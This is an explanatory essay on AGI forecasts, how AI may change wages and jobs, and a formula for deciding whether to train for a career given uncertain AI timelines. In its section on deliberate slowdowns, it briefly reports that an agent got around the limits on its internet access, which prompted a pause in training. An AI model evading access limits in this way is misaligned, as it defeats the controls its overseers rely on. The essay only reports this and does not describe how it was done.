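Todd's argument from inputs, that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows, also allows for a later date. In the 80,000 Hours interview he described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years. In the second, bottlenecks and slightly slower growth in computing power delay this to the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding gains and larger models become too expensive, and progress could plateau for several decades.

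Electricity forecasts make some slowing plausible. In a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median AI expert expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is a 2.6-fold increase in six years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold every year. Even if chips become more efficient, the two trends can't both continue for long, because AI would soon need more power than all those data centres have. Either data centre capacity will grow faster than the experts expect, or growth in the chip supply will have to slow.

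The shortage would also affect research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Nobody knows how far extra researchers can substitute for extra chips, since the paper discusses only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, say that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

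Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems could get around the chip shortage by repeatedly improving the software that runs on existing chips. This would answer the hardware objection only if the loop could keep going without new chips, and so far it seems too weak to do so.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies may also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Before then, many people had assumed that competition would prevent such pauses.

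These pauses don't seem to have delayed progress much. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. A longer slowdown would require rivals to agree on what to measure and how to check it. There has been some progress on this. OpenAI has proposed tracking how well each company's basic models predict text, and Amodei has set out what he thinks legislation should include.

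Noahpinion doubts that slowing AI progress would gain much time. Halving the rate of progress might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and the commercial and military advantages of AI make a complete halt very unlikely. But a delay that seems small to someone worried about humanity's fate can matter a lot to someone planning a career. For example, two extra years would let a student halfway through a degree finish it.

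Governments and employers could delay the effects of AI without delaying the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow AI's deployment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Some of the forecasts with the earliest dates leave out deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project said in August that it would forecast what happens if AI progress is as fast as technically feasible, and admitted that its previous forecasts had been unclear about this. A reader who thinks there is a fair chance of regulation therefore has reason to expect a later date than the project's.

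### Later forecasts and what they measure

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would exist, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, so an AI that fell short only as a barrister would not qualify.

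Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts' middle half runs from 2039 to 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all, the expert forecast implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The chance of AGI having arrived doesn't pass 50% until closer to 2060.

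The same experts were less conservative about AI's effects. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would have an impact as large as that of agriculture, or of something even larger, such as the rise of humans. That is well above the chance they gave AGI by then. For someone worried about social upheaval, the 35% is probably more relevant than the better-publicized AGI date.

The panel probably underestimates how fast AI will progress. In the survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute said that results like this suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and it had found the same for both experts and superforecasters on three earlier benchmarks. In the spring of 2026,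 the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

The panel's known errors are a reason to move the AGI date earlier, but how many years earlier is less obvious. Those errors are about benchmarks, where AI does best. An expert could be badly wrong about programming scores and still be right that a system that can do every desk job is decades away.

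Other forecasters fall between the panel and the AI companies. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was October 2032. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because the Metaculus tests are much easier to pass than a test of all remote work.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

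Most of the well-known revisions to AGI forecasts have moved the date earlier. Over about five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from roughly 50 years away to roughly five. Thousands of AI researchers also moved their forecasts earlier by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Anyone who chose a long training course in 2020 because AGI was forecast to be 50 years away had lost most of that margin by the time they finished.

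Since then the Metaculus median has moved later. When the site showed a median of October 2032, that date was a little over six years away. The expected wait had therefore grown by about a year, though it would have shrunk if the forecast date had stayed the same. A student who hurried because of the five-year forecast would have had slightly longer than she thought.

The AI Futures Project offers unusually clear evidence because it wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, and then graded it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The update also lists predictions that missed. As far as anyone could tell, the Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and a survey of how much AI was on the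 public's mind had not moved as predicted. The scenario did better on technology than on politics, which may be a reason for caution about forecasts of AI's effect on jobs.

The project's dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved past 2027 before the scenario came out, but according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, his median for the Automated Coder later moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

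In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) responded to METR's findings about Anthropic. They put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them now thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of this somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

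A simple version of the project's model shows how sensitive the dates are to estimates of how useful AI is today. The model defines "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for the Automated Coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If uplift was 4, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date becomes September 2027. If it was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030. Changing only the estimate of current uplift can therefore move the forecast by two and a half years.

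### How widely to spread one's belief

Ord concludes from this uncertainty that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In his Forethought essay, he argues that informed people from many fields have kept disagreeing even as they all responded to new evidence. Someone who settled on a narrow range of years would have to think it very unlikely that the experts who disagree see things more clearly, although among equals this should happen about half the time.

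He also points out that the experts' own ranges are wide. Kokotajlo, who is usually counted among those with short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By US presidential term, his probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A policymaker who heard only "2030" would plan for the next president and ignore the 37% chance that this AI arrives under a later one.

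Ord's own median date is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years.

Disagreement about dates is a weaker reason for a broad distribution than it seems, because some of it comes from differences in wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Ord himself suspects that many people who seem to disagree are describing different parts of the same distribution. To that extent, the spread between their published dates exaggerates how uncertain anyone needs to be about a single milestone.

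Informed people also don't all have the same information. The institute's survey closed in May 2026, and METR's report on Anthropic came out in November. An expert who answered in the spring may well have a different view now, and respect for the expert is no reason to give the old answer as much weight as a newer one. Readers can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. Epoch AI once did something like this by asking each member of its team how much they trusted various models and forecasters, then averaging the forecasts with those weights.

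But giving some forecasters more weight than others narrows the range only modestly. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 10%. Someone who trusts them equally gets 35%, while someone who trusts the first four times as much gets 50%, which still leaves an even chance of a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If this holds for AGI dates and variation means variance, relying only on the best expert would shrink the typical spread by only about 30%.

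So disagreement alone doesn't oblige anyone to adopt Ord's distribution. Someone who finds METR's evidence convincing can reasonably put the median several years before 2038. Ruling out the 2040s would be much harder to justify, because METR could publish so little of its evidence and the forecasters who have moved furthest towards 2027 have changed direction before.

The table below counts from the end of 2026. Where a source gives no figure for a year, the range shows its nearest figures on either side. Kokotajlo's row comes from Ord's essay and predates the November revision. The experts' row accounts for the 20% chance they give that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100.

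| Forecast | Milestone | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | About 20% | 20–50% | 50–90% |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50–63% | About 76% | 76–90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% |

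## What happens to a person's work once AI can do it

People who argue for acting soon assume that a person's work will be worth much less after transformative AI arrives, say in 2032. This could happen in three ways, not necessarily at the same time: AI could do the work more cheaply, a catastrophe could kill or disempower humanity, or other people could already have made the decisions that the person hoped to influence.

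The date when AI becomes cheaper than a human worker varies from job to job. Software may be able to translate contracts years before a robot can repair a boiler. Employers may also take a while to switch once AI is cheaper. A researcher at Epoch AI forecast when AI would be able to do some of his own tasks well enough for him to use the results. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that point on one task by mid-2028, but he didn't expect to lose his job by early 2029.

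A catastrophe could come before AI has taken over most jobs, long afterwards, or never. In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, Todd warns that faster scientific progress could produce new biological weapons, which would not require AI that can do everyone's work. He also describes people losing most of their influence by handing more and more decisions to AI systems. This could be so gradual that nobody could say when it happened.

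The important decisions could also come early. A civil servant might spend ten years working her way into a position to regulate AI, only to find that one company has become too powerful to regulate. She would keep her job and salary but lose her main reason for choosing that career.

These possibilities require different preparations. Savings would help an accountant whose pay collapses, but they would be useless after human extinction. The civil servant has a reason to move faster even if her job is safe from automation.

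### Why pay may rise before it falls

Todd's claim that partial automation often raises pay and employment rests largely on the examples of radiologists and bank tellers. AI is good at recognising images, so for years people have predicted that it would put radiologists out of work. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. They also talk to patients, advise other doctors and work out whether a scan can be trusted.

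The evidence for that third, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, is a 2013 study of 14 radiologists in Vancouver, who spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could do about 22% more work, which fits Todd's estimate of 20–30%. If AI did all the image interpretation, the gain would be about 57%. A hospital with long waiting lists might well respond to either gain by treating more patients with the same number of radiologists, or even by hiring more.

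The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 29,530 radiologists in May 2021 and 31,960 in May 2023, an increase of 8%. That agrees with Todd's account, but the period is short and mostly predates the best current AI. The count also can't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI. More recent training figures also agree with his account. American programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Todd's figure for average pay, about $500,000 a year, is weaker evidence because it is approximate and he gave no source.

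Automation first increased the number of bank tellers and later reduced it. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers in an average American branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours' career guide. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Banks would have needed 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers, and they opened enough that total employment rose for about two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking let customers avoid branches altogether, and employment fell.

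The banks might have opened some of those branches anyway as the economy grew, so cash machines may not be the reason for all of them. Still, the example shows that automating a task can have the opposite effect from automating the whole service.

Whether employment rises also depends on how much more of the product people want when its price falls. Most people file one tax return a year and would not file ten if accountants became ten times cheaper, but they might take many more luxury holidays at a tenth of the price. Todd gives the example of a marketer who would cost $50,000 a year and bring in $30,000, so no company would hire her. If AI raises the amount she brings in to $60,000, a company can profit by employing her.

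More jobs don't always mean better pay, though. In the career guide, Todd says ride-hailing apps made it easier to become a taxi driver, which tripled the number of drivers but cut their pay by about 20%. This helped people who wanted to become drivers but hurt many existing drivers.

The rising phase could also be much shorter with AI than it was with cash machines. Todd describes an AI that can do 0.5% of a job in its first year and becomes eight times as capable each year. It can do 4% of the job in the second year, 32% in the third, and nearly all of it by the fourth. Someone looking at employment figures in the second year would see almost no effect.

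There is some evidence of progress at that speed. The Decoder reports that AI agents can complete 16% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. That is a 6.4-fold increase, compared with the fourfold increase that growth of eightfold a year would have produced in the same period. But the agents still failed to meet that standard on most of the projects, and freelance projects, like METR's test tasks, are more clearly defined than most jobs.

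### A tenfold rise followed by a collapse

Todd thinks that what happened to bank tellers might happen to the whole human workforce. His main evidence is Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, companies invest in computing power, AI becomes able to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A shortage of labour for the tasks that AI can't yet do holds back everything else, so the people who do those tasks become more valuable.

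The career guide describes a run of the model in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, then crash towards zero. They keep rising for several years after AI can do every task because it takes time to put enough AI to work. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely.

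A much simpler calculation shows why the last 1% makes such a difference. Suppose every product requires all the tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does the automated ones in unlimited amounts for free. If everyone moves to the tasks that still need people, then:

Output per worker = 1 / s

When only 10% of tasks need people, the same workforce can produce ten times as much as when people did every task. At 1%, it can produce a hundred times as much, but increasing output further requires more human work. When no tasks need people, output no longer depends on them, and no employer has a reason to pay someone more than it costs to run the AI.

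Todd compares this to farming. Almost everyone once worked in agriculture. In rich countries only a couple of percent do now, but other work expanded to employ everyone else. In South Korea much of that change took a single generation.

Epoch AI's model is more reliable about the general pattern than about the numbers. According to the paper, the model can't yet represent wages. Todd uses "wages" to mean the output that one more worker would add, which matches pay only if employers compete for workers. Epoch AI says that the results are not its forecasts and that the quantitative ones are especially unreliable. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), explains that under the default settings the world immediately starts spending 20% of its output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. The chart's peak in 2037 is therefore not precise enough to use for choosing a retirement date.

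The model also leaves out much of what a person would experience. By default, it assumes that workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Epoch AI also offers a version where they can't move at all, and acknowledges that neither is realistic. A 50-year-old translator would need time to retrain as an electrician and may have to sell her house and move to find work, so she could earn nothing even while average wages rose tenfold.

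A model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, does include the search for a new job and covers 2026 to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by only a tenth of a point. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Todd thinks unemployment of about 10% could be quite likely, partly because people may not be able to change jobs as fast as AI improves.

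### Whether full automation must lower wages

Even if AI and robots could do everything, wages might not collapse. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Phil Trammell shows that the effect depends on how machines and people combine in production. The table gives three of his examples, with one unit of human labour (L) and either one or 100 units of machinery (K). Pay is the output that a little more labour would add.

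| How machines and people combine | Output | Pay when K is 1 | Pay when K is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can work alone, but people still add something | (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 |
| Machines are a perfect replacement for people | K + L | 1 | 1 |
| Machines are a perfect replacement, and extra workers of either kind get in each other's way | √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

In the first case, pay rises more than fivefold even though labour's share of total output falls from 50% to 9%. In the third, pay falls to about a seventh of what it was. The crowding could come from a shortage of land, energy or other natural resources. Trammell thinks this effect is weak now because only a small share of output goes to natural resources. Todd is more worried. He said in the interview that if energy is limited and AI can produce far more with it than people can, nothing fundamental holds human wages up.

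Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage. People are productive partly because they have tools, and the owners of those tools might earn more by investing in machines that work without people. For example, a builder would be worth much less to an employer who had sold the cranes to buy robots. How far wages fell would depend on how fast technology for helping people improved compared with technology for replacing them.

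The collapse in Epoch's model is possible, but both it and the permanent rise when people keep 1% of tasks depend on the model's assumptions. The more valuable that last 1% became, the more money companies could make by automating it. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but play a recording because it is cheaper and easier. He also imagines an AI judge that is faster, almost free and, on the evidence, more accurate and impartial than a human one. A society that insisted on human judges would then pay more for worse decisions, so it might soon switch to AI judges.

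Trammell guesses that most people would eventually live on investments or redistribution, even if wages stayed high. This matters to someone planning for their own security, because a person who expects high wages depends on staying useful, while a person who owns a share of the machines depends on keeping that property.

### What employment figures can tell a student

If AI were already reducing the value of some careers, the effect might appear first among young people, since beginners tend to do the routine tasks that AI does best. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. It did not find that AI had displaced workers in general.

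That 19% is a relative figure, so the gap can come from employers hiring fewer beginners or from other jobs growing faster, as well as from dismissals. Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs that AI can do are mostly done on computers, so people can often do them from home, and a company whose experienced staff are at home may find it harder to train beginners. If remote work were the main cause, we would expect a similar gap in remote jobs that AI can't yet do, and we would expect the gap to have started opening when offices emptied in 2020.

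Figures for single occupations also have several possible explanations. Todd's career guide says that hiring of the most junior software engineers shows signs of falling, while employment of senior engineers is up. But in an earlier article he attributed the weak market for engineers mostly to higher interest rates, after a hiring boom in 2022. Employment of American data scientists rose from 192,000 to 233,000 in a year, even though AI was already quite good at quick statistical analysis.

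A student choosing a subject now can learn from this evidence that a first job in an exposed occupation may be hard to get, but it is a much weaker guide to the next 40 years. Someone starting a four-year degree this year will look for work in about 2030, when AI may be far more capable than the systems behind today's figures. If Todd's example of eightfold yearly growth is roughly right, an effect that is small now may not stay small. However, companies that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff, which may lead some to hire beginners again.

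The evidence also doesn't show whether she would do better in another occupation. An occupation with 19% fewer openings might still suit a student who is very good at it, especially if she would dislike the alternative and abandon it.

### Skills that may hold their value

In the career guide, Todd suggests looking for skills that are valuable today and meet at least two of four conditions. The conditions are that the skill is hard for AI to learn, becomes more useful as people use more AI, produces something people want much more of, and takes other people a long time to learn.

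Some skills are hard for AI because it has little data to learn from. The internet contains an enormous amount of writing but no comparable record of how people move, so robots have to collect much of that data in the real world. AI also struggles with work whose results a computer can't check immediately. A company founder, for example, may not learn for years which of their many judgements were right. The same is true of people who direct research projects or try to get policies through government.

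Other jobs may last because people want a human to do them. Somebody has to take legal responsibility for the safety of a bridge, and many parents would rather leave their children with a person. Doctors and lawyers can also use their control over licensing to keep AI out of their professions, at least for a while.

But a skill that is hard to automate won't necessarily rise in value. Todd's example is a tailor whose family has made Neapolitan suits for generations. AI can't easily copy him, but better AI doesn't make his work more useful either, so his income might only grow as fast as everyone else's. An engineer who checks the work of ten AI agents is in a better position, as long as the agents still need checking. Some engineers already say they are busier than before because AI writes code faster than they can review it. Deciding which scientific problems to give to AI may become more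 valuable for the same reason.

The time it takes others to learn a skill matters because high pay attracts competitors. A waiter in an expensive restaurant may keep his job for a long time, but plenty of people could learn to do it. An electrician who specialises in data centres has fewer rivals. According to the guide, electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from data centres, but Todd says the electricians' wages have already risen a lot.

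Plumbing will probably take longer to automate than office work, because it involves complicated movements in places that are never quite the same. Todd still advises most students who could get a good office job against becoming plumbers, mainly because plumbers start from lower pay. He also thinks plumbing does poorly on the other three conditions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a consultant earns twice as much as a plumber, and that the consultant's pay falls by 5% a year while the plumber's rises by 5%. The plumber's annual pay would overtake the consultant's after about seven years, and the plumber's total earnings would catch up after about 15. If the consultant's pay collapsed in year four, the plumber would catch up much sooner. Todd's advice therefore depends on the consultant's pay declining fairly gradually, or on the consultant being able to move into work that is harder for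 AI, such as managing people or dealing with clients.

Todd thinks the case for learning a trade is stronger than it used to be for a student who can't decide between that and college, because robots would take years to spread even if they worked perfectly tomorrow. He estimates that doing all physical jobs would require about a billion robots, and the world makes only millions a year. If production started at 5 million a year and doubled every year, it would take about eight years to build a billion.

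Any list of safe skills may soon be out of date. In 2017, a widely cited study by Frey and Osborne picked social intelligence and creativity as two of the skills least likely to be automated. AI now gives many people a form of therapy and writes passable poetry. Todd's organization, 80,000 Hours, told people to learn to code about ten years ago. That worked out well, but he now calls the same advice much more ambiguous. He recommends moving from one valuable skill to the next.

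Todd expects some skills to last, but people usually learn them by doing work that he expects to disappear. A lawyer learns to advise clients partly by spending years on routine research. If AI does the research, firms may want more senior lawyers but have fewer ways to train them. Todd suggests practising management early in small, growing organisations and side projects, but there may not be enough of these for everyone who would once have joined a large firm.

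### Whether important work continues after AGI

Todd argues that later work could still be worthwhile for people who want to influence how AI turns out. In his article on why AGI could be here soon, he says unusually good opportunities to help will probably continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. In an early scenario, he puts AGI three to five years away. The period that matters would then last four to 15 years, so someone who needed five years to become useful might be too late or might have ten years left.

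Todd estimated the range by judgement rather than calculation. It depends partly on what counts as AGI. If AGI means a system that can do most remote work, people might still be needed to negotiate treaties and inspect data centres. They would have less to contribute if it means a system that is better than people at everything, including persuasion and political judgement.

What happens to a person's work also depends on how fast events move after AGI arrives. If the first systems are very expensive to run, companies may reserve them for the most valuable work, such as research, and still need people for the rest. Legislatures and courts would also take time to respond, and people could influence them during that time. But if AI research sped up enough to fit five years of progress into one, people might have to make a decade's worth of decisions in a couple of years.

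People must still have some authority, too. Todd expects a person to have far more influence in this period because they will be able to direct hundreds of AI workers. But a safety researcher would gain little from this if their government or employer let only a few senior staff use the best systems, or if AI systems no longer followed human instructions.

Todd thinks the most pivotal moments will probably come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future. If that happens soon after AGI, most of the value of work done in those one to ten years could come from the work done near the beginning. There might still be plenty of useful work in the tenth year, such as helping people adjust to losing their jobs, but it would do little to make up for being unprepared in the first year.

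## How the chance of early arrival changes the value of training

Someone deciding whether to train has to weigh the years it takes against the more productive years that should follow, which transformative AI could cut short. For example, a cook who plans to retire in three years could spend the first on a pastry course. If AI didn't arrive in that time, she would work for three years without the course or two years with it, so the course would have to make her 1.5 times as productive for her to get as much done in total.

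Now suppose there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that transformative AI arrives and makes her work worthless. She is sure of the first year, has a 90% chance of working the second and an 81% chance of working the third. She can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 years of work if she starts at once, or 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if she spends the first year on the course. To make up for the lost year, the course would now have to make her 2.71 / 1.71, or about 1.58, times as productive.

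### The break-even multiplier

The same method works for a career of any length. Let S(t) be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t. Working from now until retirement in year N is worth the sum of S(t) over the whole career, counted in years of untrained work. Training for T years and then being m times as productive is worth m times the sum from year T on. The two are equal when:

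m = (sum of S(t) from year 0 to year N) / (sum of S(t) from year T to year N)

This ratio is the break-even multiplier. Splitting the top sum into the years before and after the end of training gives another way to write it:

m = 1 + (expected years of work given up during training) / (expected years of work left afterwards)

People who train give up at most the years the course takes, so when AI is likely to come early, training looks worse mainly because fewer years are left afterwards to use it.

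The formula assumes that people produce nothing while they train, that their output stays constant once they start work, and that their work is worth nothing after transformative AI arrives. If the annual chance of arrival is also constant, at a rate r, then S(t) = e^(−rt) and the ratio becomes:

m = (1 − e^(−rN)) / (e^(−rT) − e^(−rN))

Here r is a continuous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so a rate of 10% means a 9.5% chance of arrival within a year. The table gives break-even multipliers for a 40-year career.

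| Length of training | No AI | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| 5 years | 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.72 |
| 10 years | 1.33 | 1.84 | 2.81 | 7.40 |

Without transformative AI, someone deciding whether to train for five years is choosing between 40 years of ordinary work and 35 years of better work. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, someone who starts work at once can expect 9.8 years of work before it arrives, and someone who trains first can expect 5.9. At 20% a year, the figures are 5.0 and 1.8.

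Compared with no chance of transformative AI, a 20% annual chance of its arrival raises the requirement for a one-year course by less than a fifth, but raises the requirement for ten years of training more than fivefold. This fits 80,000 Hours' advice to be cautious about starting long training, such as a doctorate or medicine, without ruling out a year or two of study.

For a person who exactly meets the break-even multiplier, expected output is the same with or without training, but training is riskier. At 10% a year, there is a 39% chance that AI arrives before a five-year course ends. Someone who only wants to do as much good as possible might accept that risk at the break-even multiplier, but someone with children to support might want a multiplier well above it.

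### Why a single date misleads

People often plan around one date, usually the median of a forecast. Suppose a student expects transformative AI in exactly seven years and is considering five years of training. She could work for seven years without the training or two years with it, so the training would have to make her 3.5 times as productive for her to get as much done, and few courses do that.

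If she instead assumes a constant annual chance with the same seven-year median, the rate is about 9.9% and the break-even multiplier is only about 1.66. There is now a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives after year seven, and in some of those scenarios she works for decades. About 80% of her expected working years after training come after year seven, and the single-date assumption leaves them out.

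Treating the median arrival date as certain is most misleading when that date falls before the training ends. If AI were certain to arrive in year four, no increase in productivity could justify a five-year course. With a constant annual chance of arrival and a median of four years, the course would have to make the student about 2.4 times as productive to be worthwhile, which is demanding but possible.

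The median year of a forecast may also be an unlikely year for AGI to arrive. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, looked at a Metaculus forecast of AGI with a median of July 2027. The forecasters gave only a 7% chance that it would arrive during 2027, and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought such forecasts were too unreliable to take at face value, and that allowing for this should flatten the distribution further.

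Two forecasts with the same median can also require different multipliers. Suppose the annual chance is 15% for the next six years and 3% after that, which is roughly the pattern to expect if AI companies either reach their goal by about 2032 or run short of chips and money. The median is 4.6 years, the same as if the chance stayed at 15%. But five years of training needs a multiplier of only 1.39, compared with 2.12 under a constant 15% chance, because a student who graduates before AI arrives can probably expect a long career.

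Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord's essay gives it, has a similar long tail. If the rate of arrival were constant and matched his chance for the first five years, the required multiplier would be between 2.0 and 2.7. Joining up the points he published, including his 10% chance of arrival after 2050, lowers it to about 1.7. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at one in five, which gives a multiplier of about 1.3 at a constant rate. So two people who disagree a lot about dates may disagree much less about whether a particular course is worth taking.

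Someone who can't choose between forecasts should average the expected years of work, not the multipliers. For example, a person might think that a 5% and a 20% annual chance of arrival are equally likely. For five years of training, the average of the two multipliers is 2.03. But the expected years of work average 11.1 without training and 7.4 with it, which gives a multiplier of 1.52. The slower scenario counts for more because it contains more years of work. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) compares a master's degree with starting work. The two tie exactly under a single median date, but the degree comes out slightly ahead when the dates are spread out.

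Lawsen used a quicker method. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Lawsen excluded the 9%, so a career that started six years late would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would have to slightly more than double a person's impact to be worthwhile.

That shortcut is exact only if the annual chance is constant and the career is very long. Under Lawsen's forecast, if AGI had not arrived within six years, it would probably take many more. Estimating S(t) for a 40-year career from the other points he quotes gives a multiplier of about 1.5 to 1.8, lower than his 2.2.

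### Output during training and after arrival

Lawsen thinks it is badly wrong to treat a doctorate as a delay when a student only learns. He compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, though the first year or two of an American programme can look a lot like school. His examples of useful student research include Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate.

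If a trainee produces a share f of what they would have produced at work, the formula counts only the remaining 1 − f as given up. At an annual chance of 10%, a doctoral student who is half as productive as a working researcher needs a multiplier of 1.33, compared with 1.67 for a student who produces nothing. For someone concerned about income, fees raise the multiplier. A student who earns nothing and pays fees equal to half the salary she could have earned needs a multiplier of 2.0.

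The assumption of constant output matters most in careers where people start with little influence and gain a lot. Suppose a person's output rises by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level, and the annual chance that transformative AI arrives is 5%. If a five-year doctorate delays all of this growth by five years, the person loses about 30% of their expected lifetime output, and the training has to make them 1.43 times as productive to make up for it. If they instead finish the doctorate at the level they would have reached by working, they lose only the output of their five most junior years, which is about 1% of the total.

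Real doctorates presumably fall between these extremes. Lawsen argued that a doctorate is closer to skipping the junior years of a career than to delaying all the later ones. That seems right for a research job that is almost impossible to get without a doctorate, but wrong for a government career in which promotion depends on years of service and an official with a doctorate still starts near the bottom.

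Some work may keep its value after AI arrives. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that superintelligent AI might take from six months to 20 years to reach the competence of senior staff, depending on the job. He compares such a system to an exceptionally bright graduate who still has to learn how the work is done.

If people can keep working normally for five years after AI arrives, the student who expected it in exactly seven years would have 12 years of work without training and seven with it. Her break-even multiplier would fall from 3.5 to 1.7. With a constant 20% annual chance of AI arriving, the multiplier would fall from 2.72 to 2.0. The extra years matter less the further off AI is.

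Training is more attractive if work continues after AI arrives, but the formula also assumes that the benefit of training lasts for the rest of the career. AI may make a particular skill obsolete well before it can do everything. If five years of training give an advantage for only ten years, the multiplier for those years has to be 1.5 for training to break even with no risk of transformative AI, and 2.03 at an annual chance of 10%. A translator who spends five years mastering legal Japanese could lose most of the benefit while still having plenty of other work.

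The formula also gives a year of work in 2027 the same value as a year in 2037, provided AI has not arrived by then. Todd objected in his reply to Lawsen that AI safety work could be worth several times more if people do it early.

### When a 30% gain is worth a year

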